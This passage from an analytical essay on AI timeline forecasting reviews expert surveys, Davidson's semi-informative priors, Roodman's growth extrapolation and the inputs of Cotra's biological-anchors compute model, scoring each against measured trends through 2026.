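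Forecasts for individual tasks moved less than the forecast for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move.

The next survey took place in December 2024 and had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". By then, at least one of the forecasts was out of date.

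### Which milestones came early, and which came late?

In the surveys, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. This makes some forecasts hard to score, since a laboratory may never try a task it could manage. A successful demonstration shows that a task is feasible, and that it may have been feasible up to a year earlier.

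The largest known error is in forecasts of when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The median forecast in the December 2024 survey was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The 2023 survey had put the milestone at about 2050, so researchers' forecasts had, if anything, moved later. AI solved one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. By late November, *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) also listed the Riemann hypothesis as solved.

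| Milestone | Survey | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Missed that date |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | Reached by the end of 2022 |
| Build a payment processing website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Reached by 2026 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet due |
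| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Reached by 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2024 | About 2054 | Reached in September 2026 |

Like the essay, answering easily googled questions better than an expert was an early success with language. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists it among the milestones that experts had expected to take years. Coding agents in 2026 routinely build websites that handle payments. Todd reports that by April of that year, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three hours, on a measure from the research organisation METR.

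Such a list calls for some caution, because the first errors to appear will make researchers look too conservative. A milestone forecast for 2040 or 2054 can already have arrived early, but it cannot yet be late. A median date 29 years away also leaves some chance of success in the first two years. If the chance had been the same every year, there would have been about a 4% chance of a solution in the 21 months after the December 2024 survey, so one surprise of that size could be bad luck. The early arrival of publishable theorems adds little evidence that researchers were too conservative, because anyone who underestimated AI at mathematics would have got both forecasts wrong.

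But the researchers also misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to be able to wire a house (17 years) before it could write a high-quality machine learning paper (19 years), prove publishable theorems (22 years) or solve a famous open problem (27 years). AI has since solved famous open problems but does not yet wire houses. Asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, respondents most often chose computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77). Researchers may have overestimated how hard it would be to automate the work they knew best.

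Laundry is the clearest example of the opposite error, excessive optimism. In 2016 researchers thought a robot would probably match a clothing-shop worker at folding within about six years. No robot could do so in 2022, and in 2023 researchers still expected this within the next ten years. Both mistakes fit Karnofsky's warning about the order in which machines acquire abilities.

### How much can researchers' dates tell us?

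Grace and colleagues caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. Comparisons with other groups have given conflicting results about how much this matters. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts up to October 2026 and found that AI experts had done better than the public and superforecasters, though they still underestimated the pace of progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports the opposite ranking from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt ran on progress in 2023, in which experts underestimated progress by more than the forecasters did.

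The surveys are therefore weak evidence for any particular year. Their dates depend heavily on wording, and barely moved during six years of progress, then moved 13 years earlier once the results had become famous. The surveys do support a more modest claim that mattered to Open Philanthropy, that many people who build AI systems did not think it absurd that machines could outperform humans within a few decades.

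Karnofsky's reading of the 2016 survey may not have been too late for HLMI, but it was probably a poor and overly late guide to PASTA, the automation of research. The date for HLMI depends on the slowest task, which may well be physical, so faster progress in mathematics does not bring it forward by much. PASTA depends on the kind of milestones that came decades early.

Respondents were also less sure than Karnofsky that such machines would quickly transform the world. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Only 29% thought it likely that if AI did nearly all research, progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years, while 47% thought it unlikely. Someone who held these views and expected HLMI in 2060 could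 reasonably not expect a transformed economy until the 2070s or 2080s. Karnofsky used the researchers' dates for HLMI but made his own argument about what would follow.

The researchers partly supported the premise of Cotra's compute model. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress more than halving funding, training data, researchers' effort or progress in algorithms. But they thought all five had contributed substantially, which fits poorly with the idea that cheap computing is the main cause of progress.

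## What could be predicted from history alone?

The surveys record what people in the field expect. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy tried to work out what someone who knew almost nothing about AI could reasonably expect. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he considered a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth founded AI as a research field, and who has received one short letter a year since. Each letter gives the number of AI researchers, the amount of computing they use and whether anyone has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

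The answer is the prior, or starting probability, in Karnofsky's table.

### From sunrises to AGI

The method starts from a question posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If all you know about the sun is that it has risen on each of the past N days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace's answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise after adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure to the record.

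If each year without AGI counts as a failure, the field had failed 64 times by the end of 2020, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson thought these estimates were far too high, because the same rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The rule's results also depend on trivial choices such as the unit of time, since counting months of effort instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

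His repair was to replace Laplace's 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, f, which stands for how easy AGI looked before anyone had tried. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (1/f + n)

If f = 1/300 and each year counts as one trial, there had been 65 failures by the end of 2021, so the chance of success in 2022 was 1/(300 + 65), or 1 in 365. The chance that all 15 years from 2022 to the end of 2036 fail is 364/365 × 365/366 × … × 378/379. This simplifies to 364/379, or about 96%, so the chance of success by then is about 4%. Davidson started his calculation a year earlier and got 4.2%.

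The 65 failures lower the yearly chance only slightly, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 365, and someone who began at 1 in 1,000 would move only to 1 in 1,065. People who say that AGI must be far off because the field has tried for so long are therefore relying on a belief that it was always going to take centuries. The failures would change an optimist's estimate much more, for example from 1 in 10 to 1 in 75.

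Two other settings, the starting date and how much each failure lowers the probability, make less difference. At f = 1/300, doubling the effect of each failure lowers the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people were already trying to automate their work, would add thousands of failed years if every year counted equally. Because technology changed very slowly for most of that time, the years before 1956 come to only 139 to 220 trials when Davidson weights each year by economic growth or technological progress. The chance by 2036 then drops to about 3%.

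### Choosing the first-trial probability

Most of the answer depends on f, for which Davidson looked to four groups of comparable cases.

| Comparable cases | Reasoning | Value of f |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the failures | Above 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 |
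| Transformative technologies that researchers are trying to build now | If there are ten, fewer than 0.5 of them should arrive in ten years | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history, with more chances in years of faster progress | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians settled an open conjecture with a chance of about 1 in 170 a year | About 1/170 |

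He considered the first group the most informative. The conjectures have the best data but are the least relevant to AGI. Their rate also comes from mathematicians working without AI, so after the solutions of 2026 it is a poor guide even to mathematics. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for f was 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. That range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

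### Counting effort instead of years

Fifty thousand people do far more research in a year than ten do, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. The number of trials in a year then depends on how fast that total is growing.

To choose f for the new trials, he asked how fast an ordinary research field grows, and used 4.3% a year, the rate for American research between 1930 and 2014. AI had grown by about 11% a year, judging by its published papers, so he counted one year of AI research as about two and a half years of ordinary growth. Counted this way, there had been 159 failed trials by 2020 and there would be 40 more trials by 2036, so the chance of success by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth increases the number of both past failures and future trials, but with f this low the extra future trials have the larger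 effect.

A third definition counts increases in the compute of the largest training run. To convert compute into research effort, he used measured progress in image recognition, where the compute needed had halved about five and a half times while total researcher-years roughly doubled. He assumed that one doubling of research was equivalent to five doublings of compute, which makes each doubling of compute equivalent to about 3.3 ordinary years. Compute doubled about 59 times between what $1 bought in 1956 and what GPT-3 used in 2020. He expected 11 more doublings by 2036 if the largest run then cost $100 million, and 21 if it cost $100 billion. The chance by 2036 is 7% in the first case and about 13% in the second.

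### How the pieces became 8%, 13% and 20%

Davidson gave 30% of the starting weight to each way of counting trials and the last 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He also put 15% on the view that serious attempts began only around 2000, when computing comparable to a brain's became affordable. Any version that made AGI likely before 2020 then lost weight because AGI had not arrived. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Deliberately sceptical inputs gave 1%, and deliberately aggressive ones gave 18%.

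He assumed slower growth after 2036, with the number of researchers rising by 4% a year and spending on the largest run staying at $1 billion, so fewer trials would take place each year. The central estimates rise only to 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

Karnofsky described these figures as "not much lower" than his own and concluded that there was no enormous burden of proof. That is true for 2036, where the prior is 8% and his estimate was 10%. But for 2060, moving from the prior of 13% to his 50% requires evidence about seven times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. For 2100 the ratio is eight. Good evidence can be that strong, but his had to come almost entirely from the compute model and the survey.

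The prior also relied partly on the compute model. Of the 30% weight on compute trials, only 5 points used the conversion from research effort. Another 10 points assumed an even chance of AGI by the time a training run matched the computation in a human lifetime, and 15 points by the time one matched evolution, using Carlsmith's and Cotra's figures. Davidson admitted that these assumptions departed somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. If all 30 points go to the conversion from research effort instead, the estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to about 6%, so the overlap is not very damaging. But it does make Karnofsky's lines of evidence less separate than his table suggests, and it is disclosed only in an appendix.

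### Objections

The reviewers Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser questioned treating research as a series of separate trials with a fixed chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, but the formula makes that year, the first, the most likely one. A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the method, said the idea of a "first trial" made no sense and the framework was useless.

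Davidson replied by building versions in which AGI needs several steps. The chance of success is then close to zero in the early years, rises, and slowly declines. If the original and multi-step versions give the same chance of AGI within a century, their yearly chances differ by less than a factor of two after about 50 years. This answers the objection about 1957 fairly well, but only because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps are left and can't rule out that just one remains.

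Other reviewers proposed different comparisons, such as the attempts to achieve immortality or turn lead into gold, or the time between Babbage's designs and working computers. Nobody has a rule for choosing among these, and alchemy would give a much lower f than aviation.

One reviewer mainly objected to reducing all this to a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%, although we know far more about the first. That difference can change a decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety pays 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far, that not investing pays 1 either way, and that one of five equally plausible forecasts has AGI near. Someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest, because investing is worth 0.6 on average and not investing is worth 1. Someone who wants to limit their worst regret invests, because the wrong choice would leave them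 1 worse off if they invested but 2 worse off if they didn't. A funder such as Open Philanthropy might care more about this than about whether the probability is 8% or 6%.

### The same calculation in 2026

By Davidson's definition, AGI had not arrived by December 2026, so the person in isolation has received six more letters with news of failure. The person would also have learned that training runs now use much more computing. It has grown about fourfold a year since GPT-3, so the largest training run of 2026 would be around 10^27 FLOP. That is already above the 2036 figure on the lower of the two paths. The last column below assumes that this growth continues for another ten years and that the number of researchers still grows by 11% a year.

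| How trials are counted | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Research effort | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| Compute, converted from research effort | 7 to 13% | 11% |
| Compute, with an even chance by evolution's total | 13 to 22% | 19% |
| All versions, with the central weights | 8% | About 6% |

A tenfold error in the size of the largest run hardly changes these results. The assumption about future growth matters more. If compute reaches only the upper of the two 2036 paths, about 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP, the combined figure is a little over 4%. Davidson did a similar calculation in advance and found that the central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

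The probability fell during the six years in which AI went from GPT-3 to solving famous open problems in mathematics. It fell partly because less time remains. The chance per year rose, though, from about 0.5% to 0.6%, because compute is growing faster than the central inputs assumed. But AI's capabilities don't affect the result, because the calculation counts each year without AGI as one more failure, however close AI came to it.

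The method's main limit as evidence, which Davidson acknowledged, is that it leaves out how close AGI is and how quickly it is approaching, which some people consider the most important evidence. One of his appendices shows how much this omission could matter. If AGI needs several independent abilities, and each had Laplace's generous 50% chance of arriving in the first year, the chance of having them all by 2036 is 0.8% with three still missing after 64 years, and 20% with only one missing. If two of the three had arrived between 2020 and 2026, the estimate would have risen from 0.8% to 12%, even with ten years left instead of sixteen. But using this version requires judging which abilities AGI needs and which are still missing, and the method was meant to avoid such judgements.

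The prior is therefore no reason today to doubt forecasts based on what AI systems can do. It is still useful for countering the argument that decades of failure make success unlikely soon.

### Extrapolating the world economy

Another common reason for doubt was that economies don't change as fast as transformative AI would require. World output has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and Karnofsky wrote that this made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

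Over many millennia, however, the growth of world output has mostly accelerated. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) extrapolated this trend. If each doubling of the economy takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of doublings fits into a finite time, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman's model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of dates. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the fitted model implied an even chance of growth above 30% a year by 2043. It also implied an even chance of infinite output by 2047. Karnofsky's range of 2043 to 2065 for explosive growth comes from this model.

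Infinite output is impossible, so the model must fail at some point. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* also allows for collapse, through environmental damage or an AI disaster, and concludes that the range of possible futures is wide. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman contrasts the historical pattern with a reasonable expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up.

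Whether economic growth could accelerate again depends on why it stopped accelerating. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) explains this using growth theory and the fall in birth rates. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. When families in richer countries began to have fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra people. New ideas also become harder to find, so growth in the leading economies has stayed roughly constant for 150 years. AI that could replace human workers would restore the feedback loop, because an economy could use its extra output to build more AI workers.

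Davidson concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible. This removes an objection to transformative AI this century, but he assumed machines that can replace people and worked out what would follow, so his argument is not evidence about when anyone will build them. Roodman's dates are close to Karnofsky's 2060, but they use no information about AI and depend on the return of an acceleration that ended well over a century ago. Karnofsky warned against putting much weight on them as a projection and used them only to argue that rapid change would not be unprecedented.

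## Which inputs of the compute model were too slow, and which too fast?

Karnofsky saw the record of past attempts and the history of growth as reasons not to dismiss transformative AI, but he took his dates mostly from Cotra's compute model. Half of that model forecasts supply: what the largest training run costs, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute required.

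Her inputs for spending and hardware implied that the largest training run of 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since GPT-3, which puts the actual figure at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Her estimate was nearly right, partly because two errors cancelled out. Her forecast of algorithmic progress was much too slow by most measurements. The spending growth she assumed after 2025 was also much too slow.

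### Money and hardware

Cotra expected the cost of a single training run to grow faster than it did. Her forecast was at least $20 million by the end of 2020, at least $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion in 2025. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, at $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. These figures cover energy and the share of the hardware's price that the final run used up. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million.

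Companies did spend heavily on compute, but mostly for purposes other than final training runs. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, so a $400 million run is about 6% of that. The rest paid for experiments, other models and serving users. Cotra had assumed that the final run would take 20% of a project's budget.

After 2025 her forecast of spending grows too slowly. She assumed spending would double every two years, or grow 1.4-fold a year, but the cost of frontier training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Her rate was low partly because her starting point was high. She derived it from a guess that a company might spend $100 billion on a final training run in 2040, which requires only modest growth from $1 billion in 2025. If spending instead started at $400 million in 2025 and grew at the measured rate, it would reach $100 billion in 2031.

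Company budgets in 2026 show no sign of slowing to her rate. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include much besides training. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than threefold a year.

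Hardware is harder to score because there are two ways to measure it. In 2020 Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. Two years later she raised the figure almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had based her estimate on, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and training runs were getting about half of the chips' theoretical speed instead of a third. Epoch's 2023 estimate for the best chips on sale, 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, is close to the revised figure.

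But a training run also needs servers, networking and energy, and its chips never sustain full speed. Dividing GPT-4's roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP by its $40 million gives 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. That beat Cotra's original forecast for 2025 three years early, so the forecast was too low, though by much less than chip prices suggest. Her assumed rate of improvement, 32% a year, was also slightly low. Crox uses a range of 35% to 60%, and notes that Epoch's published figures are not quite consistent. Multiplying 2.6-fold spending growth by a 35% hardware gain gives 3.5-fold growth in training compute, but Epoch measured 4.6-fold growth.

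Companies can also get more computation from the same machines by running them for longer. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* lists the length of training runs as a factor that Cotra and Davidson left out. The omission is mostly harmless in Cotra's model because she forecast the cost of the run itself, which already rises with its length. A separate factor for length would count it twice.

Longer training runs cannot drive growth in compute for long. *The longest training run* considers a team that must finish by a fixed date while hardware keeps improving. Starting earlier gives the team more training time but locks it into older chips. If hardware improves at a continuous rate g and the team starts L years before the deadline, the compute it gets is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* gives an upper limit on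 run length of 42.6 months if only hardware improves, and just under 10 months if algorithms improve too. If the budget also grows 2.4-fold a year, the same formula gives about six months.

### Why algorithmic progress was the largest miss

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, the only recent measurement she knew of. They took six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019, trained each until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and counted the FLOP this took. The 2019 model needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. On a curve fitted to the six results, the FLOP needed halves every 16 months.

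She had two pieces of supporting evidence. Between 1996 and 2017, the time commercial software needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months. An older study by Katja Grace covered six fields of computing, and Christiano read it as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, mainly because researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but not at a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

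Her range implies a gain of 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year, while Epoch's estimate for language models is about threefold a year. Between 2020 and 2025, her range gives a total gain of three- to sixfold, and Epoch's estimate gives about 240-fold. None of her other supply inputs for 2025 was wrong by more than a factor of about ten, even on the least favourable measure.

Most of this error was already in her source. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months implies a 1.7-fold gain each year, or only 13-fold over the five years, without any adjustment. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so the best improvements had already been made, while frontier AI still had plenty of room to improve. This is probably part of the explanation. But Epoch's analysis from December 2022 found a halving time of nine months for image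 classification too, so measuring progress from just six models may have contributed as much to the error.

### How fast do algorithms really improve?

Because algorithmic progress can't be observed directly, Epoch inferred the threefold figure by comparing published language models from different years. It estimated how much of the difference in performance came from larger models and more data, and attributed the rest to better algorithms. Any error in the estimated effect of scale therefore also distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress. Crox reports a criticism of this kind, that the method does not distinguish between making existing models more efficient and making new, larger models perform better.

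Experiments give lower estimates. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by researchers who had earlier tested individual innovations, puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size are fixed. That is close to what Hernandez and Brown found for images. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses the earlier tests, in which Gundlach and colleagues found that five widely used refinements, including better ways to encode word positions and adjust the learning rate, together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5. The tests covered progress only up to mid-2023 and left out some later tricks.

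If most refinements contribute so little, a few large innovations must account for most of the gain, and their value may depend on scale. Crox relays David Schneider-Joseph's observation that the transformer, the design behind current language models, beats older designs at today's scale but does worse in small models. An experiment on small models would therefore miss much of the transformer's value. If its advantage doubled with every tenfold increase in compute, a company that scaled up its compute ten-thousandfold would get a 16-fold gain in efficiency without inventing anything new. A statistician looking back would record that gain as algorithmic progress.

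Other measurements are far above threefold. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures how quickly the cost of matching an existing AI ability falls. One reader used part of the data to calculate that the cost falls 16- to 26-fold a year. The reader thought even these rates were too high, but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is impossible for an ability that no model has yet. These rates are therefore a poor guide to when the first transformative model will be affordable.

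Threefold is a reasonable figure for Cotra's formula as long as training runs keep growing, because the formula needs the total gain at the frontier, whatever its cause. If that growth slowed, the figure would be misleading. Cotra projected compute and algorithms separately. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead assume that investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress. Since compute and the length of the tasks AI can complete both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional. If they are right, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

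None of the compute model's inputs covers test-time compute, the computation a model does while working on an answer, which developers have increased since 2024 to improve results. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that this explains a large part of the speed-up, since GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that extra thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long. If that is right, test-time compute brought some abilities forward by a couple of years but does not change the long-run rates much.

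### What the measured rates do to the date

The growth rate of effective compute has a large effect on the model's timelines. The medium-horizon anchor, which had the largest weight, requires about twelve orders of magnitude more compute than the largest training run of 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares a forecast growth rate in effective compute of 3.6-fold a year with a measured rate of 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years at the forecast rate and about 12 at the measured rate.

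The forecast rate of 3.6-fold a year in that comparison is probably too high. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to growth of between 2.3-fold and 2.6-fold a year, and Crox puts Davidson's at about 2.5-fold. The article also gives 3.6-fold as the measured growth of compute excluding algorithmic progress, so it may have put that figure in the wrong column. At 2.5-fold a year, the same increase would take 30 years.

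Neither version of the arithmetic includes the ceilings in Cotra's model, which matter a great deal. The next table repeats the earlier simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor with different inputs. In some cases, training compute grows fourfold a year from 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, when spending is $400 million, until spending reaches her limit of 1% of American GDP in 2032. After that, compute grows only as fast as hardware and GDP allow.

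| Inputs | Anchor's median affordable in |
|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, up to her thousandfold limit | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, with no limit | 2033 |
| Training compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms as she assumed | 2038 |
| Compute fourfold and algorithms threefold, up to her limit | 2036 |
| Compute fourfold and algorithms 1.6-fold, with no limit | 2035 |
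| Compute fourfold and algorithms threefold, with no limit | 2031 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress does not change this date, because Cotra capped the total gain at a thousandfold. Her own slow rate reaches that cap in 2040, before the anchor becomes affordable, so faster progress would only reach it sooner. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggests that correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current ones, but that is true only if the cap is also removed. At threefold a year, the gain since 2020 passed her hundredfold cap for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors in 2024 and was over 700-fold by 2026.

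Without the ceiling, the date shifts by about four years depending on whether algorithms improve 1.6-fold or threefold a year, which is disputed. Either rate brings the date forward by about a decade or more, so Cotra's supply forecast was too slow in both cases, provided that fourfold growth in training compute continues into the early 2030s.

Crox made a similar correction to Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up research and investment. He entered Epoch's figures, with compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, or about 12-fold together. To reproduce the threefold algorithmic progress, he had the inputs to software research grow 2.4-fold a year, with each doubling of inputs producing 1.25 doublings of efficiency. These changes moved the model's date for AI that could automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034.

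His better-known result, about 2030, also depends on a second change, to the compute requirement. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and extrapolated from there to the compute needed for full automation. This lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. On its own, this change moves the date to 2032. Combined with the change to supply, it moves the date to late 2028. Crox then sketched scenarios in which growth slows. Full automation comes in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, 2027 or 2028 in the central one and around 2035 in the conservative one, and he averaged these to get 2030.

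The estimate of 2.5% is much less well supported than the supply figures. Crox bases it on tests in which AI systems matched human researchers who had about four hours for a task, but he concedes that the estimate is hard to ground in data and that using 0.25% or 15% instead would change the results substantially. So the claim that Epoch's numbers alone turn the old models into a forecast of 2030 is too strong, since those numbers account for about six of the ten years in Davidson's model.

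Epoch's Direct Approach model also uses newer supply data, but it estimates the compute requirement from how language models improve with scale. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model's default settings gave a median of 2036. Those settings extrapolate past trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff.

### What superforecasters expected

Cotra's errors look smaller compared with those of people who later forecast some of the same quantities. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts on catastrophic risks argued in teams and revised their predictions. About 30 superforecasters answered the questions on compute.

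| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $400 million by early 2025 |
| Spending then doubles every | 2 years | 8.4 years | 10 months |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | 7.5 × 10^17 for GPT-4 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
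| Algorithms halve the compute needed every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years, for image classification | 8 to 18 months |

The superforecasters' estimate for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was already out of date when the tournament ended, since GPT-4 had cost more. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, many of them reached such low figures by applying a modest multiplier to what they believed runs cost at the time. Some argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, that recent growth was unsustainable, or that companies had been spending for status. Those who gave higher figures started from what a large company or a national project could afford, as Cotra had.

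Spending makes the largest difference to the dates. With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 and a 20% chance that the compute for a transformative model is affordable by 2050, compared with 46% using her own inputs. The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs give a 32% chance by 2050 and a median date of about 2065. The experts' individual forecasts tended to be closer to Cotra's by about a factor of ten, but their median inputs led to dates similar to the superforecasters'. Only the experts' most aggressive inputs gave a higher chance than Cotra's, at 51% by 2050.

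The forecasters thought transformative AI was less likely than these dates imply. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while their inputs to Cotra's model imply about a 35% chance of affordable compute by then. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which suggests that many of them doubted both the model and the economic consequences of AGI. Their answers were also inconsistent, because the same group gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, even though it must be at least as likely by 2100 as by 2070.

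In a companion post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar reports when superforecasters and experts expected AI to meet a much lower bar. A single system would have to pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old video game. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the experts' was 2046.

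The XPT results are a poor reason to prefer later dates. The superforecasters were more accurate than Cotra on two inputs, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress, and on both they expected faster progress than she did. Their later dates come mainly from their spending forecasts, which proved wrong almost immediately.

### Fixed values where there should have been ranges

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suspected in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. More broadly, he thought the model was overconfident because it treated hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time".

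The table of recalculated dates shows that if Cotra had given a one-in-four chance to threefold yearly progress with no ceiling, the medium-horizon anchor's median would have been affordable by 2033 in a quarter of cases instead of none. She published a spreadsheet for readers to try their own inputs and reran the model herself, but neither widened the published curve, which gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

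A formal analysis might also have shown Cotra which inputs to spend more time on. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that her forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that she had researched the wrong things in depth.

An error in a growth rate compounds over time, unlike an error in a starting value. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* points out that if an estimate multiplies five numbers, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically wrong by less than a factor of five, because some of the errors cancel. But progress of 1.4-fold a year and threefold a year differ by a factor of about two after one year and about 1,800 after ten. In a model that allowed for this, uncertainty about supply would have grown with the length of the forecast.

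## Were the brain-based compute targets any good?

Cotra's estimate of the compute that a transformative model needs is harder to check than her supply forecasts. For now, one can only compare her anchors with the largest training runs and with what the resulting systems can do. The lowest anchor already looks too low and the highest look far too high for automating research, but there isn't yet enough evidence to choose among those in between.

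### How far training runs have got

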